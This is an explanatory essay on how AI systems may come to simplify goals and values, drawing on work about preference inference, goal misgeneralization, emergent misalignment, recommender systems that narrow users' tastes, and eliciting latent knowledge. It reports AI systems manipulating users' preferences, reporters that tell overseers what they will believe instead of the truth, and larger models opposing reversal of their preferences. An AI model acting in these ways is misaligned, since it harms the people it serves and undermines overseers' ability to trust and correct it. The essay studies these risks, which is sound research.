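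An agent that could save effort or gain status by simplifying its values would have an incentive to do so, while a carried-over habit of simplifying would be a bias. Wei Dai wasn't sure how his explanations for simplifying values apply to AI. A language model might pick up the habit from human writing even if none of the other reasons applied to it.

### Why the shortest explanation misses what people value

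A value learner that prefers short descriptions also faces a problem in working out what a person wants, however it stores its own goal. It sees only her actions, which depend both on what she wants and on how well she pursues it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) call the part that turns wants into actions the planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy, and a pair (p, R) explains the person's policy π if p(R) = π.

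They assume the agent already knows the whole policy, so it can learn nothing more by watching. Suppose the patient often misses her afternoon pill. All of these pairs predict exactly what she does.

| What she wants | How she chooses | What an agent serving that goal would do |
|---|---|---|
| To be healthy | Fairly well, but she is forgetful in the afternoon | Remind her |
| To do exactly what she does | Perfectly | Whatever she would have done, missed pills included |
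| Nothing | She acts as she does whatever she wants | Anything at all |
| To avoid doing what she does | As badly as possible | Anything except what she would have done |
| To be unhealthy | The reverse of "fairly well, but forgetful" | Make her ill |

Choosing the simplest pair doesn't lead to the reasonable one in the top row. Every pair that predicts her behaviour contains enough information to reproduce her policy, so none can be much shorter than the policy. The pairs with the perfect planner, the indifferent one and the perfectly bad one are only a few lines longer than the policy. For the perfect planner, the reward function gives 1 to any action the policy prescribes and 0 to any other, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.

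The reasonable pair must also specify which of her actions were mistakes. Suppose her policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, the perfect planner adds 50, and an account of her mistakes adds 500. Under the usual simplicity rule, each extra bit halves the probability of an explanation. The reasonable pair is 450 bits longer than the one with the perfect planner, so it is 2⁴⁵⁰ times less probable.

The last row of the table is a problem even without this difference in length. Reversing both the planner and the reward function leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the length of the description. Simplicity therefore can't reliably distinguish a person who wants to be healthy from one who wants to be ill but acts against that goal.

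Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the degenerate pairs are close to the shortest possible if the programming language can express a few basic operations briefly. They don't prove that reasonable pairs are longer, but they give several arguments for it. One is that human biases take detail to describe. In one experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after seeing the last digits of their social security numbers. A full account of this bias would have to say how strong it is and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about which behaviour is rational, so any particular account contains choices that the behaviour doesn't settle.

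The goal in the shortest pair isn't always short. If the agent concludes that the patient wants to do exactly what she does, the reward function it assigns her is about as long as her whole policy, though it is easy to plan for and she always gets a perfect score. If it concludes that she wants nothing, the goal is extremely short. In both cases the agent has misread her, and it need not gain anything from that.

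A value learner can avoid these readings only if its designers build in an assumption about people that it can't learn by observing them. A common one is that people choose better options more often, apart from random errors. Whatever the designers assume then largely determines which values the agent attributes to people, and a wrong assumption can do as much damage as a missing one.

### A coin at the end of the level

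The best-known experiments on learned goals use CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and has to reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was elsewhere, the agents still made their way skilfully to the end of the level but generally ignored the coin. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

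*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and got the same result. But when the researchers varied the training by placing the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, the agent learned to reach coins anywhere. A small amount of evidence against the simpler goal was enough to overcome whatever bias produced it.

Success rates alone can be misleading, because an agent can reach a goal without trying to. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right-hand end got a moved coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50 per cent. The small difference could have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

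"Go to the end" plausibly has a shorter description and needs less computation than "get the coin", since the agent doesn't need to recognise a coin, but none of these experiments measured description length or computation. It wasn't an easier goal during training, because the coin was always at the end and both goals earned the same reward. The agents also couldn't choose what to learn, so the experiments are evidence of bias in training but don't test whether agents have an incentive to simplify their goals.

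### Bad medical advice

More recent experiments on language models come closer to measuring length. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. If the examples are harmful in one narrow way, the model sometimes becomes harmful in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) asked why the model doesn't learn only the narrow fault.

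A model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions, but also gave harmful answers to about 40 per cent of general questions. Even when only a sixth of the examples were bad and the rest were good advice on other subjects, the model still became generally harmful. With a smaller share of bad examples, it didn't learn either behaviour well.

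The researchers did manage to confine the fault to medical advice by adding a penalty whenever the model's answers on other subjects differed from those of the original model. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time and no harmful answers to the general questions. The researchers could then compare this narrow solution with the general one, using three methods of fine-tuning.

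The general solution fitted the bad medical examples better than the narrow one, and with a smaller change to the model's parameters. Random disturbances to the parameter changes also harmed the general solution less. When the researchers removed the penalty and continued training the narrow model, it became harmful in general again.

"Give bad advice" is a shorter rule than "give bad advice if the question is medical", as long as the model already has a concept of bad advice. The size of the change to the parameters is a rough measure of a rule's length, so this is some of the best evidence that training can favour a shorter rule. It doesn't show that the shorter rule takes less computation to plan with or is easier to satisfy.

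But simplicity may not be the whole explanation, because the two solutions didn't fit the data equally well. In the comments on the post, one of the researchers suggested that the narrow model sometimes fails to recognise a medical question, and that training heavily penalises each failure. Another participant doubted that a capable model would make that mistake often. If it does, training could favour the general solution simply because it is more accurate.

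In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tested whether changing the schedule of one narrow fine-tuning run could produce a less harmful model. They found no strong alternative that fitted the training data as well and behaved better in general. They could also predict some of the harmful answers from the model's internal activity before fine-tuning, so the outcome depends partly on what the model has already learned.

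*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the effect more fragile. A few good examples seemed to reverse the misalignment almost at once, but this depended largely on response length. After the researchers corrected for length, the model again cycled repeatedly between misalignment and recovery. A change that depends so much on surface details is weaker evidence that fine-tuning gives a model a new, simpler goal.

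### Are the preferences of language models getting simpler?

If larger models had more systematic values, their choices might be more consistent. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering* with 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they preferred, then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. In the largest models, the rate was below 1 per cent.

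Utility functions also described the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

But preferences can be coherent without being simple. A ranking of 500 outcomes contains no cycles whether it follows one short rule or is completely arbitrary and takes about 3,800 bits to write down. The fitted utility functions give every outcome its own average value and spread, so they use about a thousand numbers. The experiment therefore doesn't show that larger models have shorter goals, and it didn't test whether their goals require fewer resources or less effort.

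Mazeika and colleagues also asked the models to rate futures in which their own preferences had reversed. Larger models were more opposed to reversing their strongest preferences. This resembles Ngo's conservatism, though a reversed preference is no simpler than the original. The researchers add that their results don't show current models actively resisting changes to their values.

Later work casts doubt on this coherence. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) reasoned that a model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 of the original outcomes and arranged seven versions of each from worst to best. They then asked models to choose between each version and 30 other outcomes, 20 times per pair. A model with coherent preferences would never choose a better version less often than a worse one.

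Only 59.5 per cent of the comparisons passed overall, and the rate ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 per cent across 16 model configurations. The models could tell which version was better, since they picked it 97.3 per cent of the time when they compared two versions directly. The test is strict, because one small dip across the seven versions counts as a failure, and most models tended to choose better versions more often. Coherence didn't rise steadily with model size. Without reasoning, the smallest of three GPT-5.4 models passed 25.3 per cent of the time, the middle one 54.1 per cent and the largest 41.3 per cent.

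Reasoning before answering helped more than size did, raising the smallest model's score to 58.2 per cent and the largest model's to 58.6. Of the six models that Ajayi and colleagues tested with and without reasoning, five did better with it. The exception, GLM-4.5, fell from 79.5 to 70.7 per cent. Of all these experiments, this comparison comes closest to showing that reflection makes values more systematic. But reasoning before an answer doesn't change a model's parameters, so any gain lasts only for that answer unless developers train the model on the result.

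Results from other tests differ on how stable the preferences are. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that models' answers in tests of cultural values were erratic. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) set four structural conditions for coherent moral verdicts and found that no model met all of them in all three of its scenarios. By contrast, *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) used about 150,000 queries and reports a "crystallized value core" in advanced models that doesn't reflect the diversity of human values. This result seems closer to simplification, although the paper attributes it to developers deliberately training models to be stable and controllable, and one fixed set of values may still be complicated.

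### A test that could tell incentive from bias

None of these experiments let a model choose which evidence to learn from, so they couldn't have detected an incentive to avoid evidence that would complicate its goal, though a fairly simple experiment could detect one.

The researchers would have a model act for an invented client, starting from a short description of what she wants. Before it begins, it must open one of two letters. One reveals a further wish of hers, which makes the goal more complicated. The other shows which of two equally simple versions of an existing wish is right. Both letters are free and equally long, and either would raise the expected quality of the work, judged by everything the client wants, from 70 to 80. A model that cares only about her wishes therefore has no reason to prefer one to the other.

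If the model usually avoided the complicating letter, it might only have a habit of choosing what looks simple. The researchers would therefore repeat the choice under two scoring rules and tell the model which one applies. One rule counts all the client's wishes, and the other counts only those the model has read about. Under the second rule, opening the complicating letter adds a demand the model could have avoided, so it might expect a score of 80 with that letter and 95 with the other. A habit should have the same effect under both rules, while an incentive to keep the goal easy should appear only under the second, where the choice of letter changes which wishes count.

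These invented figures show how often each kind of model might choose the letter that keeps its goal simple.

| Kind of model | All her wishes count | Only wishes it has read count |
|---|---|---|
| Cares only about her wishes | 50% | 50% |
| Has a habit of choosing what looks simple | 70% | 70% |
| Responds to an incentive to keep its goal easy | 50% | 90% |

With 400 different clients under each rule, chance alone would produce a gap of 10 percentage points or more only about once in 200 experiments.

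An extra wish makes the goal longer, and usually also harder and more computationally demanding to plan for, so the researchers would need further versions to tell which of these the model is avoiding. If the complicating letter instead listed days that don't count, it would make the goal longer but easier. A model that preferred easy goals would then open the letter, whereas one that preferred short goals would not. To test whether the model prefers goals that take less computation, they could let it reason for as long as it liked without penalty and see whether its preference weakened.

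A model might show no preference because it hadn't worked out how the letters would affect its score, so the researchers should also ask it to predict the scores. It might also recognise the test and behave as it thinks they want. A scoring rule in a prompt is also only a temporary substitute for a goal. In a more demanding version, the model would choose what it will value later. The researchers would tell it that they will train it on whichever letter it opens, and then do so.

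## Would an agent make the people it learns from simpler?

In the experiment just described, the model's choice of letter doesn't affect the client's wishes. But people's wishes change, and an agent that spends months with someone may be able to make her wishes simpler. The agent's convenient answer would then be true, whereas a riggable learner's may be false.

If the agent's goal is to give the person it learns from whatever she wants at the time, it can change what she wants without changing its own goal. Its reluctance to change that goal therefore doesn't protect her from having her wants changed.

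### Simplifying the environment

In *Simplifying the environment*, Sotala (2016) suggested that an agent with almost any goal would benefit from making the world more predictable. An environment with more interacting parts is harder to predict, so an agent that removes some of them or holds them constant can plan with less computation. People do this when they construct buildings with a steady indoor climate. Sotala credits a similar idea to Hammond, Converse and Grass (1995), who described how agents stabilise their surroundings, for example by always keeping the glasses in the same place or eating dinner at the same time.

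A care assistant could save effort by keeping all the pills in one drawer and serving dinner at six every day, without changing what its patient values. Sotala writes about environments in general and doesn't discuss changing people's values. But a value learner's environment includes the person it learns from, who may be the hardest part of it to predict.

His argument favours a goal that takes less computation to pursue, but only if the computation saved is worth more than the value lost. If the assistant judges by what its patient values now, persuading her to stop caring about outings counts as a loss, because she will go on fewer of them. If it judges by what she will value afterwards, it counts no loss, because she will not miss the outings.

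There is little evidence for a general drive of this kind. Sotala gives one example from the Go program AlphaGo, which he says gives up points to simplify a game. When a commenter asked whether anyone had observed this, he replied that he had seen people say so but had no source he could formally cite. The commenter also thought risk aversion could explain some of the other examples, such as buying insurance.

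Sotala himself mentions exceptions. A losing Go player may complicate the game on purpose, and destroying part of a well-understood world can make the rest harder to predict. If an assistant cut its patient off from her friends, her moods might become much less predictable.

### When does it pay to narrow someone's tastes?

Stuart Russell makes a more specific argument about social media in his book *Human Compatible*, which is quoted in a question on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?* Companies typically design the algorithms that select content to get as many clicks as possible. Russell argues that an algorithm can get more clicks by changing people's preferences to make their clicks more predictable than by just showing them what they like. He adds that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable.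 The person who posted the question called Russell's claim bold and surprising and asked for evidence.

Whether such a change is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the system plans. Suppose it recommends one item per round and satisfies a user with varied tastes 60 per cent of the time. If it spent two rounds narrowing her tastes, it would not satisfy her in those rounds but would satisfy her 90 per cent of the time afterwards.

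| Rounds the system considers | Expected successes if it leaves her alone | Expected successes if it narrows her tastes first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 7 | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 12 | 16.2 |
| 100 | 60 | 88.2 |

Over H rounds, leaving her alone earns 0.6H and narrowing earns 0.9(H − 2), so narrowing pays if H is greater than 6. In general, if narrowing takes c rounds and raises the success rate from a to b, it pays when

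H > bc / (b − a).

If narrowing raised the rate only to 65 per cent, the system would have to look more than 26 rounds ahead to choose it. A system that looks one round ahead never starts narrowing, because the first round earns 0 instead of 0.6.

This calculation scores each round by what the user wants in that round. Suppose the system instead scored each round by her original tastes, and the narrow content satisfied those tastes only 40 per cent of the time. Narrowing would then earn 0.4(H − 2), which is less than 0.6H however far ahead the system looked.

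The system benefits from making the user easier to satisfy, which doesn't always mean making her simpler. Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine a robot and a person making soup together in the video game Overcooked. Besides wanting a high score, the person enjoys putting onions in pots, delivering finished soups or some mixture of the two, and she comes to prefer whichever she has just done. Each soup needs three onions but only one delivery, so someone who likes handling onions has more to enjoy. If the robot counts her enjoyment as it happens, it has a reason to block her way to the plates until she gives up and starts on the onions. Her new liking for onions makes her easier to satisfy, but it takes no fewer words to describe than a liking for deliveries.

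### Two simulations

A system may benefit from changing its users even if its designers never meant it to look ahead. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied how this could happen. A system that predicts clicks can improve its accuracy by getting better at prediction or by making its users easier to predict. The researchers call the incentive to change users hidden if it doesn't affect what the system learns, and they tested whether a different training method could reveal it.

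In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that are both zero on average, so its best prediction is zero for each. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varies less at the next step. The learner can therefore accept a larger error now in return for an easier task later. With ordinary training, it almost never did so. Population-based training runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With this added, learners in large populations often gave up accuracy now to make the next numbers more predictable.

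Another test suggests that designers can't always rely on a short horizon. The learner plays a game against its own previous move, in which defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point at the next step. A learner that maximizes only the current reward should always defect. But a Q-learning agent set to ignore future rewards cooperated about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It usually repeated its last move, so when it cooperated, its current reward was usually higher because it had also cooperated the step before. The algorithm then attributed the higher reward to the current move.

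Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. At each step a user arrives, the system chooses which type of article to put at the top, and the user clicks on something. Seeing an article at the top makes that type of user more interested in similar articles. Users who are less interested in the top article become less likely to return. The researchers ran 20 trials, using the same random seeds with and without population-based training. With population-based training, accuracy improved faster, the mix of users changed faster, and users' interests drifted faster and further. After a few hundred steps, typically only one type of user remained.

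A system can simplify a group without changing anyone's values, by driving away the people who are hardest to predict. A care assistant serving a residential home might do this by being least helpful to the residents with the most unusual wishes.

Krueger and colleagues stress that they built these shifts into the environment, so the experiment can't show that real users would change similarly. It tests whether the training method makes the shifts larger. At equal accuracy, population-based training caused larger shifts than ordinary training only when accuracy was above 60 per cent, and it caused smaller ones when accuracy was low. None of the learners planned to change the users. The training method kept and copied the learners that did well, including those that did well because their users had become easier to predict. This is closer to selection by training than to an agent acting on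 an incentive.

The researchers also tried moving the learners between copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed long enough to benefit from the changes it caused. This mostly worked in the two simple tests but not in the news recommender.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) deliberately gave a recommender a long horizon. They represented each simulated user's taste as a direction on a circle and started everyone near 130 degrees. Users with tastes near 80 or 270 degrees chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. The researchers also assumed, adapting a model from economics, that users tend to adopt tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy.

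One recommender learned to maximise engagement over many steps, while a myopic one considered only the next step. The researchers used three measures to score what each user chose, and averaged the totals over 1,000 simulated runs.

| Recommender | Judged by users' tastes at the time | Judged by their initial tastes | Judged by the tastes they would have had with random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
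| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender made users' tastes converge on one small region and got 31 per cent more engagement than the myopic one. But the content was worth about nothing when judged by users' original tastes. The penalty, which rewarded the recommender for also doing well by the other two standards, prevented most of this but reduced engagement somewhat.

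The myopic recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. If people's tastes narrow while they use a recommender, that alone doesn't show that the system gains from narrowing them.

### What would show it in real users?

Neither simulation shows how often this happens to people. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which manipulation would benefit the agent, and they warn that not all real settings will be like this. They also wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence of this kind occurs in practice. Their 2024 paper cites clickbait and chatbots that flatter their users as documented cases that fit the theory, but a chatbot can flatter someone without simplifying her values.

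A convincing field study would measure people's tastes outside the platform, because what they click on depends on what the platform offers them. The study would also randomly assign people to systems with different horizons. If the long-horizon system narrowed people's tastes more than the short-horizon one, this would be evidence that it had learned to benefit from the change.

Even this comparison could mislead, because a longer horizon sometimes reduces harmful influence. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues gave the example of clickbait, which gets a click now but makes users trust the recommendations less later. A system that plans only one step ahead will use clickbait, while one that plans further ahead can learn to avoid it. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons.

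### Whose preferences should count?

If a person's preferences can change, the designers have to decide which preferences the agent should serve. The 2024 paper models changing preferences by giving a person a different reward function for each state of mind and letting the agent's actions affect which state she is in.

In the main example, an agent can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. In his natural state, Bob rates doing nothing at 10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. But seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates being shown another at 100 and doing nothing at −100. If the agent stops, he returns to his natural state.

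Suppose the agent adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them. If it leaves him alone, it gets 10 a step. If it shows him conspiracy theories, it gets −100 on the first step and 100 on each step after that. Showing him the theories therefore yields 0 over two steps, compared with 20 for leaving him alone, and 100 over three steps, compared with 30. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the agent gains by changing Bob.

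Theorem 1 of the paper generalises this to an agent that can change a person once and can't undo the change. An agent that adds up the person's ratings and looks far enough ahead will make the change if her long-run average rating would then be higher than any she could reach without it. The user with varied tastes meets this condition, since 90 per cent is more than 60.

The researchers then give another example with the same ratings. Diana is lying on the couch, tired, and an AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100. Once she has exercised, she rates it at 100 and wants the trainer to nudge her even when she is tired. Many people would want the agent to nudge Diana but leave Bob alone, although nudging her when she has said no might be paternalistic. A rule that uses only the ratings must treat the two cases alike.

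Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible rules. The middle column below assumes that Bob starts in his natural state and Diana starts out tired. It also assumes that the agent looks many steps ahead, except in the one-step rule.

| Whose preferences count | What the agent does with Bob and Diana | A further weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The person's at each moment | Changes both | Favours changes that make people easier to satisfy |
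| The person's at the end | Changes both | Would change Bob even over a single step |
| The person's at the start | Leaves both alone | Keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he starts as one |
| Those the person would have had without the agent | Leaves both alone | Gives up on helping people improve on those preferences |
| The person's at each moment, but the agent may not affect them | Leaves both alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |
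| The person's now, looking one step ahead | Leaves both alone | Permits clickbait |
| Those of one state of mind that the designers choose | Depends on their choice | The designers may choose badly |
| Those of every state of mind the person could be in, none of which may rate the result worse than inaction | Leaves both alone | Often permits nothing except inaction |

The first two rules let the agent make Bob a conspiracy theorist, while most of the others stop it from helping Diana off the couch. The designers could choose Bob's natural state and Diana's energetic one, but they would have to judge each case themselves. An agent that talks to millions of people about everything from hobbies to politics will encounter far more cases than anyone can judge in advance.

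Even an agent that serves a person's initial preferences can have a reason to change them. The paper gives the example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man called Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet. He would hate the life if he had it, and he won't pursue it unless his assistant encourages him. An assistant that serves his initial preferences will turn him into a poet and keep him at it, although this changes his preferences and makes him miserable.

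This rule can also keep people simple. Suppose the person in the soup game starts out enjoying only deliveries. If she puts a single onion in a pot, she will come to enjoy that task as much as deliveries and will make fewer deliveries. This is a loss by her initial preferences, so the robot has a reason to stop her from adding the first onion. A care assistant with the same rule might steer its patient away from a choir because she has no interest in singing yet.

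### Value capture

People also simplify their own values without any agent trying to make them. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes a person whose values are rich or still forming. She encounters a simplified, often numerical version of them in her surroundings, and it comes to dominate her decisions without her adapting it to herself. For example, a relative of Nguyen's went on holiday in Europe with two friends who wore Fitbits, which count steps. The friends wouldn't go to the opera with her because it didn't involve enough steps.

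Nguyen draws on a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, they pursued different missions, and applicants had to think about what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, a school that worked on something the ranking didn't measure, such as serving a poor local community, fell in the ranking and lost donations and applicants. Most of the schools gave up their distinctive missions. The administrators may have kept their values and responded to pressure, but most applicants seemed to care about the ranking for its own sake.

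A simplified value can spread even without such pressure. The United Nations publishes an index that ranks countries by quality of life. Its creators warned clearly that the ranking was a gross oversimplification, and no concrete rewards depended on it, but governments still became intensely concerned with their positions.

Nguyen explains this by the rewards that clear values bring. A person with a score knows how well she is doing, can compare herself with others and can easily justify her choices to them. She also avoids the slow and sometimes painful work of deciding what she cares about. By her current standard, she may well have an incentive to simplify, much as a moral philosopher may gain status from a simple theory.

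Nguyen doesn't object to using a simple measure if it is checked against a richer value. Someone who wants to feel healthier can aim for a daily number of steps, then ask after a few months whether she feels better, and change the target if not. This is a working simplification, while value capture is closer to goal replacement. Nguyen says that people he has talked to slid from the first into the second, putting on a Fitbit to be healthy or happy and finding years later that they had forgotten why.

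The change can be hard to detect. An academic may keep saying that she values wisdom while judging every article she writes by its citations. A value learner that relied on her words would learn the richer value, while one that relied on her behavior would probably learn that she wants citations.

A care assistant could cause value capture without deceiving anyone. Suppose it gave its patient a daily wellbeing score based on her steps, meals and pills. She might enjoy watching the score rise and gradually come to care about it more than about seeing her friends. Her values would then have a shorter description, take less computation to plan for and be easier to satisfy. An assistant that judged itself by what she wanted at the time would have a reason to introduce the score. Nguyen's cases show that people's values can change in this way, but no AI system caused those changes by pursuing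 a goal of its own.

### Choosing a simpler life

Some people simplify their values and are better off. A lawyer may retire, lose interest in her reputation and find that she cares mainly about her garden and her grandchildren. An assistant that tried to keep her ambitious would serve her badly. Nguyen accepts that even value capture isn't always wrong, because the clarity can outweigh what is lost. Many people buy a Fitbit because they expect it to change what motivates them.

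It is hard to say what separates her case from capture. Her consent isn't enough, because people can willingly adopt a value that suits them badly. Nguyen compares this to accepting a software licence, where people agree to the whole package and have no say over the details. Whether the value came from someone else doesn't matter much either, since a friend taught Nguyen to love jazz and he then developed his own taste in it. Approval doesn't work as a test, because accepting it afterwards would excuse what the agent did to Bob, and requiring it beforehand would rule out helping Diana.

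Nguyen puts more weight on whether a person keeps adjusting her values to her own experience. When he took up rock climbing, he adopted the usual goal of doing harder and harder climbs, and it made him miserable. He began to enjoy himself when he decided to look for elegant climbs and do them gracefully. By this standard, the lawyer's simpler values are her own if she would notice that retirement was making her unhappy and could change her mind. Someone who judges her life only by a wellbeing score can't easily do this, because she takes a high score to mean that all is well.

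An agent can allow such changes if it has no incentive to cause or prevent them. Krueger and colleagues point out that removing an incentive to change people's preferences is different from adding an incentive to preserve them. They often prefer removing the incentive, because people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

Researchers could test whether an assistant has a stake in what a patient wants by varying how much work her wish makes for it. Suppose she is unsure whether she still cares about her weekly outing. In one version, the assistant can arrange the outing with a single message, and in the other it has to plan for hours. She would get the same outing in both and give up nothing for it, so the assistant has no more reason on her behalf to talk her out of it in the second version. If it talked her out of the outing more often in that version, the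 extra work would be the likely reason.

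## What changes when the overseers are less capable than the agent?

A patient can tell whether her assistant took her out this week. But she may not be able to tell whether it chose the right dose of a drug, or who can see the pictures from the camera it installed to detect falls. As an agent becomes more capable, its overseers can judge a smaller share of what it does. This affects which goal the agent learns and whether it has a reason to let anyone correct it.

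### How much feedback would it take?

Suppose the care assistant is choosing between two goals that might describe what its patient wants. One includes health, independence, company and privacy. The other leaves out privacy and is 10 bits shorter. If each extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, the assistant starts with odds of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000 to 1, in favour of the shorter goal. If the two goals agree wherever the patient can judge, her ratings are equally likely under both, so the odds will still be about 1,000 to 1 after a million ratings.

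Only cases in which the goals disagree can change the odds. Suppose the longer goal is the right one, and the patient judges such cases correctly 70 per cent of the time, with independent errors. If the assistant knows how reliable she is, each correct judgement multiplies the odds for the longer goal by 7/3, and each mistake divides them by 7/3. In 20 such cases she will typically be right 14 times and wrong 6 times, which multiplies the odds by (7/3)⁸, or about 880, and nearly cancels the head start.

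| How often she judges correctly | Cases needed, on average, to cancel 10 bits |
|---|---|
| 90% | 4 |
| 70% | 20 |
| 60% | 85 |
| 55% | 345 |
| 50% | No number is enough |

The number of cases also grows in proportion to the difference in length. If privacy took 50 bits to describe, the amount Carlsmith allows for a concept, a patient who was right 70 per cent of the time would have to judge about 100 cases.

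These figures depend on her errors being independent. If she overlooks the camera in the bedroom every time, the assistant learns no more from asking her about it 20 times than from asking once. Shared errors can also raise the odds of the wrong goal. Suppose she forgets about privacy so often that she sides with the shorter goal in 60 per cent of cases, while the assistant still assumes she is right 70 per cent of the time. After 20 cases, the odds in favour of the shorter goal will typically have risen from 1,000 to 1 to about 30,000 to 1.

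The assistant gains nothing from this mistake. But it has little reason to look for cases that would correct it, because at such odds one more answer would rarely change what the assistant does.

### Telling the truth or predicting the judge

Overseers face a similar problem when they ask a capable system questions that they can't answer themselves. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show under each possible plan, and people approve the plans whose videos look good. If a thief took the diamond and put a fake screen in front of the camera, the video would still show a diamond. To predict that video, the system would have to take the screen into account, so the information that the diamond is gone must be somewhere in its workings. The designers therefore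 add a reporter, a component that reads those workings and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases where people know the answer.

At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training. A direct translator finds the relevant facts in the system's workings and states them in human terms. A human simulator predicts what someone watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. Their answers match whenever the viewer would be right. But if the thief's screen fools the viewer, the translator will answer that the diamond is gone and the simulator will answer that it is safe.

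Christiano and his co-authors first considered penalising complexity to make training favour the translator. The translator might be shorter than the simulator for a modest system, but longer for a very capable one. The simulator needs a whole model of how people think, so its length depends only on people. The translator only needs a rule linking each human concept to the system's workings, but if the system came to represent the vault as atoms or fields, the rule for finding "a person in the room" could become very long.

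Penalising computation has a similar weakness. The translator can reuse work the system has already done, while the simulator has to reason through the video as a person would. But if that reasoning is fairly easy, the simulator needs the same amount of computation however large the system grows, while the translator needs more because it has more to search. Christiano and colleagues find this counterexample less discouraging, because a clever choice of training questions might make the simulator need more computation than the translator.

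The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes another proposal, which is to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. A simulator could get around this by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the possibilities a viewer might believe. Its answers would then vary more without being more honest.

The simulator does have one clear advantage in that its goal is easier. If people make a mistake in the training data, the translator loses points for contradicting them and the simulator doesn't. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training and an agent can learn the pattern of those mistakes, then every agent that always does as well as possible by the evaluator's standard is a simulator (Theorem 5.1).

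Even perfect feedback in training doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an engineer labels code as correct or faulty and makes no mistakes in training, but would miss some subtle faults elsewhere. An agent that predicts whether the code works and one that predicts the engineer's label would both score perfectly in training. By Theorem 5.2, a training method that is indifferent between equally capable agents may produce either one.

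A method with a simplicity bias isn't indifferent, so this theorem doesn't necessarily apply to it. But the bias helps only if the honest agent is simpler, which Christiano and colleagues couldn't guarantee. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the agent and its developers divide the world into the same variables, so they leave out the difficulty of translating between different sets of variables, which could make the honest agent more complex.

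The difference in length might be negligible anyway. *What Values May an AI Learn?* considers a chatbot with a separate component that learns to score possible replies. This component could favour honesty by comparing each reply with what the chatbot believes, or favour replies that the user will accept by comparing each one with what the chatbot expects the user to believe. The chatbot probably makes both comparisons already to predict the user's response, so neither rule is much shorter. Reward then favours the rule that pleases the user, who sometimes rewards a convincing falsehood. In this toy model the scoring component learns from scratch, whereas language models are first trained on a great deal of human writing, which may give honesty a better chance.

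### Can a strong model learn from a weak teacher?

Experiments give some grounds for hope. In 2023, Burns and colleagues trained strong language models on the judgements of weaker ones, as a stand-in for people training systems more capable than themselves. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* that the strong models avoided some of the weaker models' errors without ever seeing the correct answers. They did better when they were first given some extra training on unlabelled material related to the task.

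Simplicity bias may help explain this. If a strong model already has a good concept of the right answer, "give the right answer" could be a shorter rule than "give the answer a weaker model would give, including its mistakes". The bias would then favour the rule the designers want. But the strong models still made some of the errors, and Harris and colleagues expect the most persistent ones to be systematic. For example, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that often earns approval.

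People's approval can also rise without the answers getting better. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training on human feedback made a language model's answers more convincing to the people judging them but not more often correct. One would expect this result from a model that had learned to predict its judges. But the study measured the model's answers, which could be misleading for other reasons, so it doesn't show that the model's goal had become simpler.

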